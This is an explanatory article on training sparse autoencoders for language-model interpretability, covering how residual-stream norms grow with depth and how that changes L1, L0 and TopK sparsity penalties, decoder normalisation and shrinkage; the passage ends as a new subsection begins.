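# Handling residual norm differences across layers when training sparse autoencoders

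## Background: the residual stream and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few learned directions. Mechanistic interpretability researchers train SAEs on language models because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, whereas a direction found by an SAE often matches one recognisable concept. They usually train a separate SAE for each layer they want to study. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's release of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

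Lieberum and colleagues report that the vectors that go into these SAEs vary in length by multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites in the model. This variation matters because SAE training balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty, and the two respond differently when the inputs get longer. Practitioners therefore rescale activations before training, drop some tokens, or tune each layer separately, and each of these choices affects how to read the resulting numbers.

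### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which processes each position separately. Each sublayer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector that accumulates these updates the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

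Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ as two additions:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering the layer. At each token position it is a list of $n$ numbers, with $n$ in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for some large ones.

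The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, $\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2}$, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Confusingly, the "Norm" in the equations above is something else: an operation that divides a vector by a measure of its own size. Most recent models use the version that Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, known as RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2} = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

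The $g_i$ are learned gains, one per coordinate. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. Both normalizations discard the vector's overall scale. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm maps (3, 4) and (30, 40) to the same vector, roughly (0.85, 1.13).

The placement of normalisation matters more than which version a model uses. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) contrasts two placements. The original transformer used "post-norm", which normalises the sum, $\mathrm{LN}(f(x) + x)$, and so resets the scale of the stream after every sublayer. This design had trouble with exploding gradients, and the current standard is "pre-norm", $f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$. In a pre-norm model, each sublayer receives a rescaled copy of the stream, but the stream itself isn't rescaled until a final normalisation before the output. Its norm can therefore change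 between layers, and it usually grows with depth.

Gemma 2 applies an RMSNorm at the end of each sublayer as well as at the start, which rescales the update but keeps the residual stream a plain sum. The Kimi Team's Attention Residuals make a larger change. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that they replace the running sum with an average of earlier layer outputs, using learned weights. Most of the SAE literature concerns models with the plain sum.

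McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) explain in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that, with pre-norm, the next block's computation depends far more on the direction of the residual stream at a position than on its scale, so a coordinate can become very large without changing that computation much. Scale does matter during the model's training, because gradients passing back through the normalisation shrink in proportion to 1/RMS. By default, an SAE on the residual stream receives the raw vector $h_l$ rather than the normalised vector that the model's sublayers use, so it also has to fit the length that normalisation removes.

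### The autoencoder and its loss

Write $x$ for the activation vector at one token. An SAE has an encoder, which turns $x$ into a long list of mostly zero numbers, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each of the $M$ entries of $f(x)$ belongs to one latent. Latent $i$ has a row of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which determines when it switches on, and a column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, its decoder direction. Its activation $f_i(x)$ is never negative. The reconstruction is then

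$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

which is a fixed offset plus some amount of each active direction. The encoder bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the point at which each latent turns on. Some implementations also subtract the decoder bias from $x$ before encoding, but this changes nothing essential, since one can absorb the subtraction into $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ afterwards.

$M$ is much larger than $n$. The Gemma Scope SAEs have between about 16,000 and a million latents, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. (Many papers say "feature" where this terminology has "latent". Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" for the learned unit, to keep it apart from whatever concepts the model really represents.)

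With so many directions available, good reconstruction alone would be easy and uninformative. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the input. The penalty $S$ grows as the code becomes less sparse, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. SAEs commonly achieve sparsity in one of three ways.

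**L1.** The encoder uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the penalty is the sum of the activations, $S = \sum_i f_i(x)$. This is easy to train, but it penalizes an activation's size as well as its presence, which pushes activations below the values that would best reconstruct the input. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured this "shrinkage" in a one-layer model and found that it got worse as $\lambda$ rose (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

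**L0 with JumpReLU.** Here $S$ is the number of active latents, so a large activation adds no more to $S$ than a small one. The JumpReLU function passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and otherwise returns zero. A count has no useful gradient, so in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train the thresholds with an approximate gradient computed from inputs close to the threshold.

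**TopK.** The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared error alone, with no penalty term and so no $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues list setting the sparsity level directly and avoiding L1 shrinkage among the method's advantages.

### Why an activation needs a decoder length

Suppose a latent has activation 6 on some token. That number means nothing by itself. The latent contributes the vector $f_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, and the same vector comes out if the activation halves and the decoder column doubles:

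$$f_i\, d_i = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} f_i\right)(2 d_i)$$

If a latent has activation 6 and its decoder column $d_i$ has length 1, it adds a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction. Halving the activation to 3 and doubling the column to length 2 leaves that vector unchanged. Halving the latent's encoder row and encoder bias halves a ReLU latent's activation on every input. A JumpReLU latent also needs its threshold halved. The same rescaling works with any positive factor, so a trained SAE belongs to an infinite family of SAEs with identical reconstructions and different activations.

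This is a more serious problem with an L1 penalty, because rescaling also lowers the penalty. The penalty on our latent has dropped from $6\lambda$ to $3\lambda$, although the reconstruction and the set of active latents are unchanged. A factor of 1,000 would reduce it to $0.006\lambda$. Without a constraint, the optimiser can shrink the penalty towards zero by growing the decoder, which removes the pressure towards sparsity. Rescaling doesn't change an L0 penalty, which counts active latents, but the activations still have no fixed unit. TopK keeps the largest activations, so stretching one latent's encoder row can change which latents are kept. The selection is sure to stay the same only if every latent is scaled by the same factor.

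The older remedy fixes every decoder column at norm 1. Lieberum and colleagues renormalise the columns after each training update and remove the part of each gradient that points along the column, since that part would only change its length. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor suite for Gemma 3, keeps the same procedure. The procedure is somewhat fiddly because the projection needs careful synchronisation with Adam, the usual optimiser, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Aligned Training*.

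Tom Conerly and co-authors at Anthropic took another route in April 2024. Their note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) leaves the columns free to take any length and changes the penalty instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

Halving $f_i$ and doubling $d_i$ now leaves the penalty unchanged, so this rescaling no longer helps to reduce the loss. Conerly and co-authors believed this was the most important change from their earlier training setup, though they said they had not tested every decision separately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the new term a reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty. When they used it to train Gated SAEs, which choose latents and estimate their size in separate steps, they no longer had to keep re-initialising latents that had stopped activating.

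The two conventions lead to the same quantity. With free columns, Anthropic's note says, a feature's activation is conceptually $f_i \|d_i\|$ and no longer $f_i$. That product is the feature magnitude:

$$m_i(x) = f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction has a length equal to the latent's activation times the norm of its decoder column. If the columns have unit norm, this length equals the activation. If the columns can have any norm, dividing each column by its norm after training and multiplying the matching encoder row and encoder bias by that norm makes the two equal without changing the SAE's outputs. *Llama Scope* (2024), a suite of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, applies this conversion so that each column gives only a direction and the activation gives the full strength.

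Anyone comparing published activations has to know whether each study normalised its decoder. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, ask that comparisons record the decoder normalisation. Magnitudes are also lengths of vectors, so they don't simply add up. For example, two latents at right angles with magnitudes 3 and 4 together add a vector of length 5.

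### Measuring sparsity and error

Two numbers usually summarise a trained SAE. L0 is the count of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with that of the laziest possible guess, which is to predict the mean activation $\mu$ every time:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

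An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean activation. Some papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

The two pull against each other as $\lambda$ changes. Anthropic's note has results for SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model, with a normalised squared error of the same general kind as FVU:

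| λ | L0 | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 |

With the strongest penalty, the SAE uses about a tenth as many latents per token as with the weakest, and its error is about 2.7 times as large.

L0 and FVU have no units. If every activation and its reconstruction were multiplied by 10, the numerator and denominator of the FVU would both grow by a factor of 100, so the FVU wouldn't change, and neither would the number of active latents. Feature magnitude would grow by a factor of 10, because it is a length in the same units as the SAE's input vectors.

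Latent magnitudes are comparable within a single SAE because all its latents share the same units, but it is less clear whether a magnitude of 5 at layer 4 means the same thing as a magnitude of 5 at layer 30. Suppose two SAEs with unit-norm decoder columns are trained on raw activations from these layers of the same model, and a latent in each has magnitude 5. Both latents add a vector of length 5. But if residual vectors had a typical norm of 20 at layer 4 and 400 at layer 30 (invented figures), the vector added at layer 4 would be a quarter as long as a typical residual vector, and the one at layer 30 a little over one per cent as long. If someone had instead rescaled each layer's activations before training, neither magnitude would be a length in the model's own units.

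## How residual norms change with depth

Published measurements show that residual norms usually rise with depth, by factors from about five to more than forty in the models below. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner gave the first systematic account in 2023. Turner had run dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, the 48-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and plotted a histogram of the residual norms at each layer. Heimersheim had independently seen the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They then compared a range of models, including Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia. Their averages exclude the first position in the sequence, whose norm changes differently with depth.

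On a logarithmic axis most of the curves had long straight stretches, which means exponential growth. Between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, the norm rose by a factor of about 1.045 per layer. That sounds modest, but it compounds over 36 layers:

$$1.045^{36} \approx 4.9, \qquad (1.045^{36})^2 \approx 24$$

The residual norm doubles roughly every 16 layers and ends up about 4.9 times larger. An SAE's reconstruction error is measured in units of squared norm, which ends up about 24 times larger.

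Not every model followed this pattern. In the smallest, GPT-2 small and its compressed version DistilGPT2, the norm grew faster than exponentially, so the curves bent upwards even on the logarithmic axis. In some EleutherAI models the norm fell over part of the network, which surprised Heimersheim and Turner.

### Where the growth comes from

Some growth follows from addition alone. If a layer adds an update $u$ to the stream $h$, the new squared norm is

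$$\|h + u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot u + \|u\|^2$$

When an update is orthogonal to the stream, the middle term is zero and the norm still grows. To prevent growth, updates would have to point against the stream repeatedly. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) consider this unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Updates of equal length would not make the residual norm grow exponentially. If they were all at right angles to the stream, the norm would eventually grow like the square root of the number of layers. If they all pointed along the stream, it would grow linearly. A constant 4.5% growth per layer requires updates that get longer as the stream does. Each layer's combined update would need to be about 30% as long as the stream if it were at right angles, since $\sqrt{1.045^2 - 1} \approx 0.30$, but only 4.5% as long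 if it pointed exactly along the stream. Heimersheim and Turner found that GPT2-XL falls between these two cases. Its actual outputs were much too short to explain the growth if they were at right angles to the stream, and would have produced far too much growth if they were perfectly aligned with it.

This is puzzling because every sublayer in GPT2-XL receives a normalised input, so the stream's length can't pass directly through to the output. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Either the later layers have larger weights and so produce longer outputs from any input, or some property of the input survives normalisation and makes the outputs longer.

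They gave a toy example of the second possibility. Take two vectors of norm 1:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 1, -1, 1), \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 1, 1, 1)$$

Suppose one neuron detects an alternating pattern and another detects a difference between the first and third coordinates. With large weights, $x$ gives these neurons inputs of 200 and 0, while $y$ gives them 100 and 100. A sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, turns these into about (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). (Heimersheim and Turner wrote 0 instead of 0.5, but the conclusion still holds.) The second output is longer, although $x$ and $y$ have equal length, because $y$ contains more of what the neurons detect. If residual vectors accumulated features with depth, outputs could grow even if the weights didn't.

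To tell the two explanations apart, they first looked at attention. Each layer of GPT2-XL has 25 attention heads, and each head has a matrix, $W_{OV}$, that converts what the head reads at one position into what it adds at another. They measured each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which indicates how long its outputs are on random inputs. These norms grew exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the norms of the real attention outputs, which supports the larger-weights explanation. But when they fed a random normalised vector through all 25 matrices in a layer and added the results, the sum was about five times longer than the real attention output. They suggested that real heads may attend heavily to the first token, whose contribution could be small, or that random vectors are a poor stand-in for residual vectors.

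The MLPs were given random vectors with the same mean (0) and variance (1) at every layer, so any growth in the output had to come from the layers themselves. Between layers 30 and 43, the output norms grew exponentially, at the same rate as those of the real MLP outputs. The norms were again much larger than the real ones, and the random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real inputs did.

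None of the individual MLP weight matrices or biases had norms that grew at the expected rate. The fraction of neurons with a positive input did rise exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, and it also rose for random vectors. The growth therefore seems to be a property of the layers' parameters, but bigger weight matrices in later layers are too simple an explanation for the MLPs. Heimersheim and Turner said they hadn't fully understood the mechanism. They also said random vectors might contain more features than real ones, in which case the second explanation may still account for some of the output length.

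Their software folded the learned gains of each normalisation into the weights that follow it, so some of the growth in the attention matrices could be growth in the gains. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that these gains change in size with depth across 16 language models, and that about 99% of their dimensions follow a shared trajectory from layer to layer. The gains could therefore plausibly carry a depth-dependent scale, but this doesn't show how much of GPT2-XL's growth came from them.

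### Overwriting and cancelling

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that the norm grows because overwriting old content is easier than removing it. Suppose an early layer added a vector $v$ that is no longer useful. A later layer could delete it by adding $-v$, but that layer receives only the normalised stream, where the size of $v$ depends on everything else at the same position. The layer would have to predict the missing scale to give $-v$ the right length.

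If each layer writes new content 4.5% larger than the layer before, the model doesn't need to remove old content. The old vector stays in the sum, but each normalisation scales down the whole stream, and newer vectors are longer. At this rate, which is GPT2-XL's, a vector added at layer 5 shrinks to about a fifth of its original size relative to the stream by layer 41.

They offered this as a guess. One difficulty is that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, heavily penalises exponentially growing weights. They later added that training code often exempts normalisation gains from this penalty, so a model could increase its outputs through the gains with little penalty. Csordás and colleagues also cite weight decay, but to explain why later layers don't fully compensate for the stream's larger norm.

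The EleutherAI models with falling norms are stronger evidence against a universal rule. A norm can fall only if some updates cancel part of what is already in the residual stream. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that these models had learned to predict the normalisation scale well enough to delete content. If so, cancelling is easier than the overwriting argument assumes.

Llama 3.1 70B seems to cancel and grow at once. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the stream, on ten grade-school maths problems. After the early layers, updates in the rest of the first half mostly pointed against the stream, which they read as erasing features. Around the middle the sign flipped and later layers mostly strengthened what was there. The residual norm nevertheless grew rapidly over the network. The two findings are compatible, because an update shortens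 the stream only if its cosine with the stream is below $-\|u\| / (2\|h\|)$. For an update 30% as long as the stream, that means below −0.15. A weaker opposing component removes some old content while the norm still goes up. (Cosine similarity is a crude measure of erasure, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, since an update can erase one feature and write another at the same time.)

### Measurements on newer models

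Residual norms still usually grow with depth in models that keep the plain residual sum. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) averaged norms over 10 million tokens, mainly in Pythia models, and confirmed that they increase across layers. The falling EleutherAI curves therefore look more like local exceptions than a family-wide trend, though norms that rise overall can still fall over some layers. Csordás and colleagues' results for Qwen 3 were similar to those for Llama 3.1.

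Models that also normalise sublayer outputs are a harder test, because there the weights can't freely lengthen the updates. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters with different placements of normalisation and measured them on 1,000 Wikipedia samples. In ordinary pre-norm models the variance of the coordinates grew linearly with depth at initialisation, but exponentially once training had progressed. With outputs normalised as well, they describe growth as roughly linear:

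$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{l+1}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(x_l) + \beta_0$$

where $\beta_0$ is the nearly constant variance of one update. If the coordinates average to zero, their variance is the squared norm divided by the number of dimensions. Linear variance therefore means a norm that grows only like the square root of depth.

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, derive a looser upper bound for trained models of this design, citing Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as examples. The average size of a coordinate can grow at most linearly with depth, and the variance at most quadratically. For pre-norm models with weight decay, their bound is exponential, but models need not reach it, and a GPT-2 XL that they trained stayed below it.

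The most detailed figures for such a model come from Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, who ran short stories through Gemma 2 27B and averaged from the 50th token onwards. The last two columns here are calculated from the reported norms:

| Layer | Mean norm | Average change per layer since previous row | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
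| 0 | 940 | – | – |
| 12 | 3,300 | +200 | +11% |
| 31 | 19,400 | +850 | +10% |
| 42 | 29,200 | +890 | +4% |
| 43 | 25,100 | −4,100 | −14% |
| 45 | 42,900 | +8,900 | +31% |

The norm at the last layer is about 46 times the norm at the first, and the squared norm about 2,100 times, so normalising the outputs hasn't kept the norm small. From layer 12 to layer 42 the norm rises by a nearly constant amount per layer, so the squared norm rises roughly quadratically. This fits the form of Kan and colleagues' ceiling but is faster than Kim and colleagues' approximation. The learned gains on the output normalisation may explain the difference, since they can enlarge a layer's update after it has been normalised. Updates that point partly along the stream would also make the norm grow faster. The exact shape of the growth is uncertain because the table includes so few layers.

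Hollowell attributes the drop at layer 43 to Gemma's final normalisation. That operation comes after layer 45, so it can't reduce the norm at layer 43 directly, although the last layers may have adapted to it during training. Either way, someone who fits a smooth curve to the earlier layers would badly mispredict the norms at the last few.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the residual norm of Gemma 2 2B also increases with depth on a multiple-choice benchmark. Norms vary greatly between model families. In the Qwen vision-language model used in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), mean norms at layers 22 to 24 are about 244 to 391, less than half the norm at Gemma 2 27B's first layer.

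The rule may not carry over to designs that drop the plain sum, such as Attention Residuals. The version that *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes still adds updates within blocks of four transformer layers, but the total no longer has to accumulate over the whole depth. Norms can still be uneven in such designs. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports experiments in which the output magnitudes of the block version of Attention Residuals varied substantially from block to block.

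### Mean norm, root-mean-square norm and spread

A single "norm at layer 20" hides the differences between tokens. There are two common ways to average over them. The mean norm is the ordinary average of the lengths, $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|$. The root-mean-square (RMS) norm squares the lengths first, averages them, and takes the square root:

$$\mathrm{RMS\ norm} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}$$

(The RMS inside RMSNorm averages over the coordinates of one vector. This one averages over tokens.) The two differ by an amount that depends on the spread of the norms, which the coefficient of variation, CV, expresses as the standard deviation divided by the mean:

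$$\mathrm{RMS\ norm} = \mathrm{mean\ norm} \times \sqrt{1 + \mathrm{CV}^2}$$

Two tokens with norms 3 and 5 have a mean norm of 4, a CV of 0.25 and an RMS norm of about 4.12. The RMS norm is always at least as large as the mean norm, and it is the one that matches a squared-error loss.

For ordinary tokens the difference is often negligible. High-dimensional vectors tend to have similar lengths: 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates would give a CV of only about 1%. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reports that norms concentrate in this way across eighteen models. Real coordinates aren't independent, however, and Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured larger spreads on text from ten corpora. These are their values three quarters of the way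 through three models, with the ratio of RMS to mean norm that each implies:

| Model | CV, last prompt token | RMS ÷ mean | CV, all prompt tokens | RMS ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 1.003 | 140% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 1.003 | 479% | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 1.13 | 99.6% | 1.4 |

The ratios are approximate because the published CVs are averages over the corpora. In Llama and Qwen, the last prompt token's norm varies so little that either average would work. Pooling all prompt tokens changes this, largely because of the first token. Its norm peaks at 310 times the usual size in Llama-3.1-8B and reaches 11 times in Gemma-3-12B, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026).

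Even at the last prompt token, the CV for Gemma 2 9B ranges from 17% on medical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the model's output normalisation is the cause. Guda also tested Gemma, but on structured prompt sets rather than varied corpora, which may be why norm concentration looked more general in that study. On tokens that Gemma 2 9B generated itself, the CV fell to 21%, so the CV depends on the text as well as the architecture.

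The spread also changes with depth, and in Aparin and Gaintseva's models it was smallest after the last transformer block. Squaring the growth factor for the mean norm, as in the step from 4.9 to 24, therefore gives the growth factor for the mean squared norm only if the CV is the same at both layers. If the CV fell from 50% to 20%, the true growth factor for the mean squared norm would be about 17% smaller than the squared one.

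## How input length changes the sparsity penalty

Inputs with larger norms raise an SAE's squared error faster than its sparsity penalty, so a sparsity coefficient λ that suits one layer can be too weak at a layer with larger norms. The size of this mismatch can be calculated from the loss function.

### The same loss in different units

Write each raw activation as $x = C u$, where $C$ is a single number for the whole layer. Take any SAE with unit-norm decoder columns that reconstructs $u$ as $\hat{u}$, using activations $g_i$. To get a matching SAE for $x$, keep both weight matrices and multiply the biases, and any JumpReLU thresholds, by $C$. The same latents are then active, and the activations and reconstruction are all $C$ times larger:

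$$f_i = C g_i, \qquad \hat{x} = C \hat{u}$$

Substituting these into the L1 loss gives

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i = C^2 \left[ \|u - \hat{u}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{C} \sum_i g_i \right]$$

With an L0 penalty, the number of active latents $N$ is the same for both SAEs:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda N = C^2 \left[ \|u - \hat{u}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{C^2} N \right]$$

The factor $C^2$ outside the brackets scales every SAE's loss equally, so it doesn't change which SAE is best. Training on $x$ with coefficient λ is therefore equivalent to training on $u$ with λ/C for an L1 penalty, or λ/C² for an L0 penalty. The L1 result also holds for Anthropic's version with free decoder columns, because feature magnitudes grow with $C$ too.

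(Some code averages the squared error over the $n$ coordinates instead of adding it up. The same λ is then $n$ times stronger. This makes no difference between layers of one model, but it can trip up anyone who copies a λ from another codebase.)

In GPT2-XL, the residual norm at layer 41 is about 4.9 times the norm at layer 5. With a shared λ, the sparsity penalty at layer 41 is therefore weaker relative to the reconstruction loss, by a factor of about 4.9 under L1 and about 24 under L0. Multiplying layer 41's λ by the same factor would undo this. In Gemma 2 27B, whose norm grows about 46-fold from the first layer to the last, the L0 factor would be about 2,100. Lieberum and colleagues, who used an L0 penalty for their Gemma 2 SAEs, rescaled the activations before training so that λ would transfer better between layers and sites.

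The derivation compares a set of activations with a longer copy of itself. Real layers also differ in what they contain, so correcting λ for length needn't give two layers the same L0. One of the early public SAE releases is a good illustration. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained 12 SAEs of about 25,000 latents each, all with an L1 coefficient of 0.00008. Some of the results were:

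| Layer | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 99.15% |
| 3 | 25.75 | 96.97% |
| 6 | 49.68 | 93.90% |
| 9 | 71.10 | 92.05% |
| 10 | 53.79 | 91.12% |
| 11 | 59.16 | 93.30% |

Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that the squared error grows quadratically with the input norm and the L1 term only linearly, so the sparsity penalty was relatively weaker for the SAEs on later layers. Bloom thought this would explain the rise in L0.

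Input length probably explains part of the difference between layers. But if it were the only cause, the weaker penalty would have raised L0 and lowered the relative error, whereas both rose. Between layers 0 and 9, the unexplained variance rose from 0.85% to 7.95% even though the SAE used almost six times as many latents per token. The deeper layers must also be harder to reconstruct from a few directions, as Bloom hints in remarking that variance explained "still gets worse" with depth. Length alone also doesn't explain the drop in L0 after layer 9, since GPT-2 small's norms generally keep rising with depth.

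### Shrinkage and cut-offs for a single latent

The simplest SAE has one latent with a unit-norm column $d$ and no biases. Suppose its input is $x = a\,d$, a feature of size $a$. The SAE must assign this input an activation $f$.

Under L1, it minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2} \quad \text{if } a > \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \text{otherwise } f = 0$$

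*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives an example with λ = 1, where the SAE represents an input of 1 as ½.

Under an L0 penalty, storing $f = a$ adds λ to the loss, while storing 0 adds an error of $a^2$. The SAE therefore keeps the feature at its full value if $a^2 > \lambda$ and otherwise drops it.

JumpReLU training leads to the same cut-off. In the Rajamanoharan and colleagues paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to a latent's threshold $\theta$ has two competing parts: the reconstruction error that a slightly higher threshold would add, and the penalty it would save. With only one latent, their formula reduces to

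$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = (\theta^2 - \lambda)\, p(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the density of encoder outputs (before the JumpReLU) at the threshold. Gradient descent raises the threshold while $\theta^2$ is below λ and lowers it while $\theta^2$ is above λ, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. In a full SAE it also depends on how much of the input the other active latents have left unexplained.

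Now take two layers with typical norms of 20 and 98 (again a ratio of 4.9), and use λ = 2 at both. Suppose each layer has a faint feature that is 5% as long as a typical residual vector and a strong one that is 25% as long:

| Feature | Norm of layer | Size $a$ | Stored under L1 | Lost under L1 | Stored under L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 20 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Faint | 98 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 20% | 4.9 |
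| Strong | 20 | 5 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| Strong | 98 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 4% | 24.5 |

L1 subtracts the same amount, λ/2 = 1, from every feature it doesn't set to zero. The fraction lost is λ/(2a), so it is larger where norms are small. The strong feature loses a fifth of its size at the shallow layer and only 4% at the deep one. L1 therefore also distorts comparisons between layers, since the feature's true sizes differ by a factor of 4.9 but its stored sizes differ by a factor of about 5.9. An L0 penalty avoids this distortion for the features it keeps, though it still sets the faint feature to zero at the shallow layer and keeps it at the deep one.

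Relative to the typical norm, the L1 and L0 cut-offs both shrink by a factor of 4.9 between the shallow layer and the deep one. The L1 cut-off falls from 5% of the norm to about 1%, and the L0 cut-off falls from about 7% to 1.4%. Restoring the L0 cut-off takes a 24-fold increase in λ only because that cut-off is the square root of λ.

Real SAEs have thousands of latents with overlapping directions, so one can't correct shrinkage just by adding λ/2 to each activation. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage in a toy model that represents 32 sparse features in 8 dimensions. Bal trained L1 and TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the toy model's hidden activations, then kept the same latents active and refitted only their sizes. At an L0 of about 4, the refit raised the L1 activations by 22.5% and recovered 91.2% of that SAE's reconstruction gap. It changed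 the TopK activations by only −0.05%.

Refitting may do less for SAEs trained on language models, because an L1 penalty can also push the encoder and decoder towards poorer directions, which larger activations can't correct. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report evidence that this happens in practice. They measure shrinkage with a number γ, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error. An SAE without shrinkage has γ = 1. In the example above, γ would be 0.8 for the strong feature at the shallow layer and 0.96 at the deep one, with the same λ.

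### TopK and the settings that still depend on length

TopK SAEs have no λ to distort. If the inputs and biases all become $C$ times larger, so do the numbers from which the encoder picks the $k$ largest, and it picks the same latents. The loss becomes $C^2$ times larger, but there is no sparsity term for it to outweigh. A value of $k$ therefore means the same number of active latents at any input length. (Whether every layer should have the same number is a separate matter.)

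TopK SAEs often have an auxiliary loss, which trains latents that have stopped activating to reconstruct the remaining error. The weight of this loss relative to the main loss could depend on input length. Gao and colleagues avoid this by normalising both terms. They normalise the main error by a constant computed at the start of training, and the auxiliary error separately for each token because the size of the error changes as the SAE improves.

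Several other settings depend on length in any SAE that uses them.

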